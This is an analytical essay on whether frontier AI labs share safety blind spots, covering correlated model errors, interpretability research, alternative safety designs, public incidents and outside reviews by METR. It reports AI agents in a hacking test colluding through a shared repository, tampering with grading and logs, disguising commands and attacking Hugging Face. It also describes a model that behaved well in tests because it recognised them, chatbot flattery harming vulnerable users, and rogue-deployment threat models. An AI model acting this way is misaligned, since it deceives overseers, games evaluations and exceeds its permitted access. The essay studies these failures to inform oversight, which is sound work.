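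In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether choosing models from different families would reduce shared errors. They asked 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to judge true and false statements. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both probes classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

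The benefit was small because two models' shared errors depend on their accuracy as well as on how correlated their errors are. Across pairs of models, the share of false statements that both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a partner's accuracy mattered more than whether it came from another family. Dung and Mai's advice can therefore be taken too far, since a safeguard with unusual weaknesses is a bad choice if it is much less reliable than the alternatives.

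The probe results are also relevant to representation engineering, which works with a model's internal activity too. Shared errors fell from 13.3% with the models' written answers to 9.1% with the probes, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers (0.28 against 0.25). Reading the internal activity of two models therefore did not provide the independence that Dung and Mai's table might suggest, at least for simple factual statements.

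Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They paired each statement with its opposite, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It can't catch two models that consistently choose the same wrong statement, which is more dangerous because their agreement makes them appear to know the answer.

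Combining different kinds of safeguard may work better than combining similar models. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two AI models judging agents' actions were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent safeguards, while one AI judge combined with a set of fixed rules was equivalent to about two.

All these studies used ordinary questions or tasks that researchers had labelled in advance, so we can't use their figures to estimate how often safeguards would fail together in a catastrophe. They do show that a second opinion from another company's model isn't necessarily independent. They offer no evidence that the founders' reading or friendships caused the shared errors.

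### Why the labs use the same techniques

Dung and Mai trace the overlap to how companies build language models. A company first trains a model to predict a large body of text, then trains it on examples of good answers, and finally uses feedback to improve its behaviour. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training all fit easily into this sequence. Feedback also makes models more helpful and less likely to insult customers, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would want it.

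The alternatives have practical disadvantages. Iterated amplification would require people to break down one task after another, and a Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than a conventional model for the foreseeable future. A lab that switched to either could fall behind its rivals. That risk could explain why the labs haven't switched, even if their staff had no teachers or donors in common.

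The techniques share an origin. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Shane Legg helped develop training on human feedback in their 2017 paper, and people with close ties to one another brought the method into several labs. If that shared background had narrowed these researchers' ideas, all the methods they produced should have had similar weaknesses.

Christiano and colleagues also proposed iterated amplification in 2018. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced debate with colleagues the same year. The same small group thus produced some of the most unusual techniques in the table as well as the standard one. Companies mostly adopted the standard one, which was cheap and improved their products, so commercial pressure explains that choice better than a lack of imagination does.

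Shared lineage could still have played a part if it made managers too confident in the standard method or too slow to pay for trials of alternatives. Showing this would require records of how labs decided which techniques to fund, or a comparable developer with different origins that had made different choices.

### The rise and partial retreat of mechanistic interpretability

Cost has less influence on what a lab's researchers study than on what goes into its products, so shared tastes can shape research more. The best-known example of such a taste is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations, which was popular among both McLean's interviewees and MATS fellows.

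Dan Hendrycks has blamed some of this enthusiasm on Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote that the field's track record should determine how much attention it gets. They described a series of methods that had raised hopes and then disappointed. In one study, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a large model involved in a single task, and those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

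This is a serious case against the research but much weaker evidence about who made it popular. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite no grant records, hiring decisions or interviews to show that funders or Anthropic's leaders drove interest in it. Hendrycks also has a stake in the argument, since he works on representation engineering, the alternative he and Hiscott recommend.

Anthropic's leaders favoured the approach. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei called for more work on interpretability and hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. But he also gave practical reasons, including laws that require companies to explain some decisions and the scientific value of understanding what models have learned about biology. Those reasons could persuade people with no connection to effective altruism.

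Google DeepMind's researchers, meanwhile, were losing confidence in the sparse autoencoder, one of the field's main tools, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features that people may be able to name. They had spent much of 2024 on it and gave it lower priority in March 2025. Late that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team announced a broader change. The team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models and would now choose practical problems, measure its progress on them and try the simplest methods first.

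The team said it had measured the wrong thing. It had tracked how accurately the tool reproduced a model's activity without knowing how much accuracy safety required. It had also expected classifiers built with the tool to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The tool was still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but the team didn't think this justified how much the field had invested in it.

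Google DeepMind changed its approach to interpretability but did not abandon it. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda's team acknowledged that suppressing the signal might itself have caused some of this behaviour, but thought this unlikely. If the team is right, a method that looked inside the model revealed a problem that ordinary tests had missed, as a second layer of defence should.

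The episode partly supports the critics. Nanda's team noticed a "strong bias" among interpretability researchers, including its own members, towards fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques. Such a shared preference can keep many people working on the same idea for too long. But the team changed course once it had better tests, while Amodei was calling for more investment. Labs with overlapping histories drew different conclusions about how ambitious the research should be.

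Commercial pressure may also explain the retreat, since practical work is easier to justify to an employer. The team denied this, saying Google gave it a lot of autonomy. A denial by employees is weak evidence, but the disappointing results the team cited are reason enough for the change. The team also thanked critics from universities and the safety community, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, for making the same points earlier.

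Readers of the announcement blamed the community's culture for opposite mistakes. One said that interpretability had dominated for years because of "genius worship", and linked to Hendrycks and Hiscott's article. Another suspected that effective altruism's emphasis on measurable impact had discouraged researchers from seeking deep scientific breakthroughs, and saw the retreat as part of that trend. Either could be right, but if the same culture can explain both the enthusiasm and the retreat, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the explanation.

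The popularity of interpretability may have made the labs' safeguards more varied by leading researchers to a safeguard with different weaknesses, even if it also wasted money. Dung and Mai used representation engineering to represent all interpretability methods and attributed only two failure modes to it, fewer than to any other technique that requires few resources to use.

### Approaches from other starting points

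Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build Scientist AI, a system that isn't an agent, whereas most of the techniques above try to give a capable AI agent good aims. One part would develop theories to explain observations. Another would use those theories to answer questions and give the probability that each answer is right. Developers would train the system from scratch to weigh all the theories that fit the evidence, instead of rewarding it for answers that people like.

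If this worked, the system would have no goals of its own to hide, so Dung and Mai think it would avoid deception. They are less sure that it would remain safe as it became more capable. Goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and people could still misuse a system without goals.

Bengio's idea has different technical roots from the labs' usual methods, but its funding is less independent. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it, and the first donors included Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn had also been early funders of frontier labs. Their support for LawZero is evidence that shared donors don't always finance similar safeguards, but Bengio was already one of the most famous researchers in AI, and an unknown scientist with an equally unusual plan might have had more trouble raising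 money.

Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, borrows from the mathematical checking of critical software. Developers would write down what counts as safe, build a model of how the AI system could affect the world, and use a verifier to show that the risk of harm stays below a set limit. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded some of this work, so some of the money comes from outside the usual donors.

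*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that such guarantees depend on the safety rules and the model of the world. If a blind spot leads developers to leave a danger out of both, even a perfect proof won't reveal it. The paper also warns that very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. At one failure per million uses, a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures.

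These alternatives would diversify the labs' defences only if a lab could use them. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for Scientist AI or iterated amplification while they fear falling behind, and suggest that well-funded public projects might. They also recommend keeping some techniques in reserve, such as designs for AI agents that don't resist being switched off, in case the standard methods stop working.

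Combining techniques is difficult too. Labs can add interpretability to a model they have already trained, but debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process. Scientist AI may avoid this problem, because Bengio's group also proposes using it as a guardrail for conventional AI agents. A lab could then keep its existing product and add a check that someone else had built differently. Dung and Mai think researchers still need to do substantial experimental work to find out whether Scientist AI can be combined with today's models.

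## What incidents and outside reviewers have revealed

Safeguards and risk assessments have already failed in public several times. If the labs have serious blind spots, some of these failures should involve threats that nobody at the company had considered. Checking this requires looking at what the company's framework covered at the time of each failure and who had already raised the danger.

| Incident | Framework in force | Did it cover the threat? | Classification |
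|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery and users' mental health, from 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | No | Foreseen but poorly handled |
| Sexualised images made with Grok, 2026 | xAI, 2025 | No | Choice of scope |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, version 2 | Yes | Foreseen but poorly handled |
| Rise in AI hacking ability, 2026 | OpenAI, version 2; Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI's did; Anthropic's had no threshold | Foreseen, with safeguards partly ready |

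None of the four is a clear blind spot, though parts of the first and third come close.

### Flattery and users' mental health

OpenAI finished releasing the flattering GPT-4o update ten days after it published its second framework. The framework did not cover flattery, and OpenAI had just removed persuasion, the nearest category. Mowshowitz objected to the removal, but he was worried about models with extreme powers of persuasion, not chatbots that praise bad ideas. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained in Fortune (2025) that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning existing models that a developer has trained further. Those tests would not have looked for flattery either.

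The clearest early warning came from the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes how he tried ChatGPT soon after its release and suspected that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions. He raised the possibility in August 2023, 20 months before the update.

According to OpenAI, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users, although the company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. In this case, the user was the likely victim. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused primarily on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This came closest to being a blind spot, but the company's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots. They had not yet turned that work into a test that new models had to pass.

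*On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post by a MATS fellow, quotes Calvin French-Owen's July 2025 reflections on OpenAI, where he saw more attention to practical risks, including self-harm, than to theoretical ones such as power-seeking AI. If he is right, a preoccupation with terrorists and superintelligence is a poor explanation for the neglect of ordinary users in this episode.

After the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and an unreliable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive conversations and said it was strengthening them for long ones. That October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests.

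OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 51% on emotional reliance and 27% on mental health, while the October version scored 98% and 93%. The test conversations were deliberately hard, so these scores do not show how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use. Still, such a large improvement in under two months suggests that the main obstacle had been lack of attention, since OpenAI evidently knew how to train the behaviour once it had a test.

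The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI by 1 December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that some of the families allege ChatGPT drove their relatives to suicide. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement until the courts had heard the facts.

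Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent judgements. Many of the claims resemble earlier ones against Meta. These critics had learned what to look for from dealing with social media, so they started from a different place than most AI safety researchers.

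The medical evidence is also unsettled. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a chatbot's flattery and false statements could combine with a user's existing vulnerabilities to feed delusions, but calls this mechanism provisional. Østergaard is convinced that chatbots can cause delusions, but he considers his own opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it.

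The choice to leave mental health out of a framework for catastrophes is harder to defend given how many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February 2026. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their distress, since many people have such thoughts without using a chatbot. But even a small harmful effect on a group this large could add up to the thousands of deaths or grave injuries that OpenAI counts as severe.

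### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. xAI's framework, as METR had summarised it the month before, covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not this kind of abuse.

Campaigners against image-based abuse had warned about faked sexual images for years, and Cohere's framework already listed child sexual exploitation. Because the threat was known, its omission from xAI's framework is best understood as a choice about what the framework should cover. A company can reasonably handle such images through its product rules, but xAI's rules did not prevent the abuse.

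The main lasting change came from lawmakers. The European Union banned AI "nudification" apps. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced.

Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks do not cover sexualised images either, yet the scandal centred on Grok. Companies whose frameworks share a gap don't necessarily fail in the same way, because much depends on the products each company sells and the rules it enforces outside its framework.

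### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some tasks were impossible by mistake, and that most of the agents that tried to cheat had impossible tasks.

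OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents installed software from a shared repository that was not designed to keep its users apart. They noticed each other's activity there and started leaving messages in directory names. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work.

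Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents tried to replace the target software, alter their logs and tamper with the grading. On 11 July about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale.

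This was a correlated failure inside a single lab. Thousands of separate sandboxes gave much less protection than their number suggested because they shared one repository. Hundreds of agents also acted on the same false belief.

OpenAI's framework had warned that a model good at hacking might get past sandboxes. A fairly specific warning had also come from within the safety community, in the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which praised the framework for taking misalignment inside the company seriously but called its suggested safeguards "quite concerning/inadequate".

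Safety experts made a more specific criticism in February 2026, five months before the break-in. They accused OpenAI of failing to put the required safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for hacking. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were mandatory only if the model could also act alone for long periods, and said the model had not shown that ability (Fortune, 2026).

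Each side can cite OpenAI's text. The column of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy, but the column describing the danger refers to hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. By July this distinction was unlikely to help OpenAI, because the agents had reportedly worked on their own for days.

Cooperation among the agents comes closer to a blind spot. The framework mentions models that collude with the models overseeing them, but not hundreds of agents that organise themselves to cheat. Shanghai AI Laboratory had listed collusion between AI systems as a threat, so people in the field had foreseen the general danger. Even so, one of METR's investigators seems not to have expected the form it took, and wrote a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

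The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The company now requires a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing. The extra computing could explain why OpenAI had monitored selectively, regardless of what its staff had read. OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written summary of press coverage. This could bring safety work closer to the people who build the models, or leave nobody with overall responsibility for it.

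After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, Axios reported. This is the best evidence from these incidents that two labs with a shared history failed in the same way. But both companies were testing increasingly capable agents, and developers often lower a model's safeguards to measure how well it can hack. Any company that ran such tests without reliable isolation would have faced the same danger.

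### The rise in hacking ability

Unlike in the other cases, the labs had prepared years in advance for models that were better at hacking. OpenAI had tracked the threat since December 2023, and governments and companies far outside the safety community agreed that it was serious. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. It had a written definition to compare the model with and a reason to act before anyone had used Astra in an attack.

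OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff, who can interrupt dangerous activity. The company also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for models it planned to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

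The framework was more useful for warning of danger than for planning a response, because it didn't specify the safeguards for this level. OpenAI later said that the break-in and the Astra results together made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent.

Anthropic, by contrast, removed the references to hacking ability from its policy in the February 2026 revision. The previous version had kept hacking ability under "active assessment" without making it a formal category. GovAI found no explanation for the removal in the policy and suggested that Anthropic might consider a catastrophe from hacking unlikely. The two labs have unusually close historical ties, yet they made different choices about one of the best-known threats in the field.

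This case also suggests that shared origins can widen a lab's view as well as narrow it. The researchers who persuaded the labs to write frameworks got them to define dangerous hacking ability before any model had it. A more varied group might have added other threats but would not necessarily have noticed this one sooner.

### Hindsight and missing cases

It is fairer to judge a warning by whether it was specific enough to act on, because after almost any incident someone can find an old post that predicted it, much as the tsunami estimate stood out after Fukushima. Østergaard's warning and the experts' criticism of OpenAI in February both pass this test. Østergaard identified the people at risk, and the experts identified a missing safeguard and the model that needed it.

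Hindsight also affects the companies' own accounts. OpenAI described its testers' unease about GPT-4o in a report written after the update had failed. Testers probably feel similar unease about many models that turn out to be fine, but nobody publishes reports about those.

The choice of incidents creates another bias. OpenAI features in three of the four, partly because it has so many users and published detailed accounts of what went wrong. A company that disclosed less might appear safer. Anthropic, for example, announced its breaches only after a rival's disclosure. If another lab had similar breaches and never looked for them, it would still appear to have had none.

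Incidents also tend to involve harms that happen quickly and have an obvious source. If AI gradually weakened a democracy or made workers easier to exploit, there might never be a single event for reporters to cover. A real blind spot would be especially hard to find because people might not connect the harm with AI at all. So the fact that four well-known incidents revealed no clear blind spot is only weak evidence that the labs have none.

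### When Anthropic must bring in reviewers

One remedy is to have outsiders check the labs' work. Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a risk report if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and has a public version that omits too much for a reader to properly judge Anthropic's conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time.

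Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. GovAI considers these conditions for outside review narrow and thinks that, in the meantime, Anthropic will largely be "grading its own homework". Anthropic responds that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such review, so it is treating it as an experiment.

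The policy has stronger rules about who may review. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and good reasons to be candid, so their income, reputation and success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The trust must approve the choice. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

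These rules would exclude someone who might go easy on Anthropic out of loyalty or for money, but not someone who shares the company's assumptions. A reviewer could have the same mentors, donors and former employers as Anthropic's safety staff, or have helped design the policy itself, and still qualify.

### What METR found

Anthropic began using outside reviewers before this rule existed. METR reviewed a pilot report in October 2025 and published four more reviews of all or part of the company's risk reports in 2026. The reviews covered automated AI research and sabotage by misaligned AI, subjects METR specialises in.

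METR has also tested the labs' defences directly. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026 METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses. Both companies' security teams had missed these problems, so people with a similar outlook to a lab's staff can still find mistakes the staff overlooked.

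METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

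METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one very hard to stop. It expected this to change within months.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came close to the kind of rogue deployment METR was worried about. They organised themselves and attacked another company without permission, but they did not quite meet the definition because OpenAI had started them for a legitimate test. In this case, METR's shared background with the labs helped it ask the right question.

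### Another viewpoint or a second check?

METR proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023, and several of its staff used to work at the labs. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt on the Hugging Face investigation. Cotra and Greenblatt had taken part in McLean's interviews with AI safety experts. All three knew a great deal about misaligned AI, and it would have been hard to find equally qualified people with no ties to the field.

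If a lab's risk report contained ten errors about the threats it covers and left out two other threats, a reviewer from the same tradition might find eight of the errors but neither omission. That review would be a very useful second check, but it would not reveal the blind spots. METR's reviews are mostly of this kind, since METR assesses how well a lab has dealt with threats that both already agree are important.

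METR takes several steps to protect its independence. It does not accept payment from the companies for these assessments, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The four companies in the pilot had no right to approve the final public report. METR also states whether a company has removed anything important to METR's conclusions, unless the report explains the omission elsewhere.

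METR is open about the limits of these protections. Until it approved the release of its private information, any company could have left the pilot without public notice. METR did not contest every redaction, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. It also avoided drawing attention to differences between the companies. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced some of these decisions. One reader commented on the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

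OpenAI had more control over the Hugging Face investigation. It chose the dates to examine and could remove any non-public information. It also limited exact quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although METR's private report had more than a hundred. METR accepted about $400,000 worth of free AI model use. But OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps, which METR thought greatly improved the report.

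According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations after such incidents, which would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the company's planned fixes would work. In the Hugging Face case, METR's remit excluded OpenAI's planned fixes, OpenAI's own investigation, and earlier incidents during training. METR could explain in detail what the agents had done but could not judge whether OpenAI would prevent it from happening again.

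The investigators also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read in a short time, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. If those agents used the same kinds of models as the ones under investigation, they might have missed the same things. An outside reviewer is less independent when it relies on the lab's own technology.

### Clinicians, governments and security specialists

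OpenAI's work on mental health shows what reviewers from another profession can add. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated ChatGPT's responses or advised the company. They knew from experience how a person in crisis might speak, and few AI researchers have that experience.

The clinicians' ratings also showed a smaller improvement than OpenAI's automated tests. In difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, clinicians found 39% fewer bad answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. In the automated test, the rate of bad answers fell about 89%, from 73% for an earlier version of GPT-5 to 8% for the new model. The two comparisons used different older models, so they can't show that the automated test was wrong, but they are a good reason not to rely on it alone.

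Any two clinicians reached the same verdict on an answer only 71% to 77% of the time, and much of that agreement could be due to chance. Two raters who each marked 80% of answers as good at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). OpenAI didn't publish the figures needed to calculate the actual rate of chance agreement. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to know which disagreements reflect valuable differences in viewpoint and which are noise.

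The timing of the clinicians' involvement also matters. OpenAI says it first maps possible harms, then starts measuring them, and then asks outside experts to review its definitions. Experts who join at the third step can correct how a company handles a harm it has identified, but they have less chance to suggest one it has missed. A psychiatrist who had seen the early plans for ChatGPT might have asked about delusions much sooner.

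Government institutes can draw on a wider range of people. The UK's AI Security Institute has employed both Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at two labs, and many of the researchers who compared work on scheming AI with the ape-language studies. An institute with both experienced insiders and sceptics is more likely to notice a shared assumption. But METR notes that it partners with the institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so a government's opinion may be less independent of METR's than it appears.

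Security specialists would bring different experience. The agents' first step towards Hugging Face was finding that supposedly isolated programs shared a repository, which an engineer could recognise as a weakness without any opinion on misaligned AI. Security firms also look for faults across a company's systems, while AI evaluators often concentrate on the model. But a firm that knew only ordinary hackers might not have expected the agents to organise themselves, so the best review would have included both security specialists and AI evaluators.

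Each additional reviewer with confidential access to a lab's models also gives thieves another target. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. The added risk is a reason to choose a few reviewers with very different skills over many with similar ones.

### Whether dissent reaches outsiders

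Reviewers depend on people inside a lab to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

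Outsiders can't tell from these statements what information the researchers shared or whether they had permission. A lab needs to protect secrets, including details that could help someone steal or misuse a model, and a well-meaning employee can break a reasonable rule. But if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI punished a researcher over contact with the organisation it had recently invited to investigate. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell a reviewer.

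OpenAI did not cut ties with METR. Results from tests of its monitoring system came out less than two weeks after the dismissals. A company can welcome a formal review, with agreed rules about what the reviewers see, and still object to informal conversations between its staff and the same reviewers. But someone may mention a problem in those conversations that the formal review was not designed to find.

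Earlier accounts from OpenAI were mixed. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Leo Gao, a researcher there, as saying that the company published most of its work relevant to existential risk, though he added that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler said he met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. At Anthropic, a senior researcher described colleagues as "generally very free to publish things", though writing up results took time they could spend on other work. These are a few people's recollections, and those who still work at a lab have reasons to be diplomatic.

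According to the post, another former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. Friendships between safety researchers at different labs, which critics see as a source of groupthink, may also help a warning get out when a company won't publish it. The dissenters in the dismissals were also safety researchers, and the outsiders at the centre of Korbak's account belonged to the same community. This shared background did not stop the dissenters from challenging their employer.

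In its policy, Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, to let staff report violations anonymously, and not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. It also plans to pay an outside organisation to check about once a year whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. But the anonymous reports go to people inside the company, and the annual check covers only procedure. An employee who thought Anthropic was preparing for the wrong threats would still have to persuade colleagues who had helped draw up its list of threats, or take the risk of going public.
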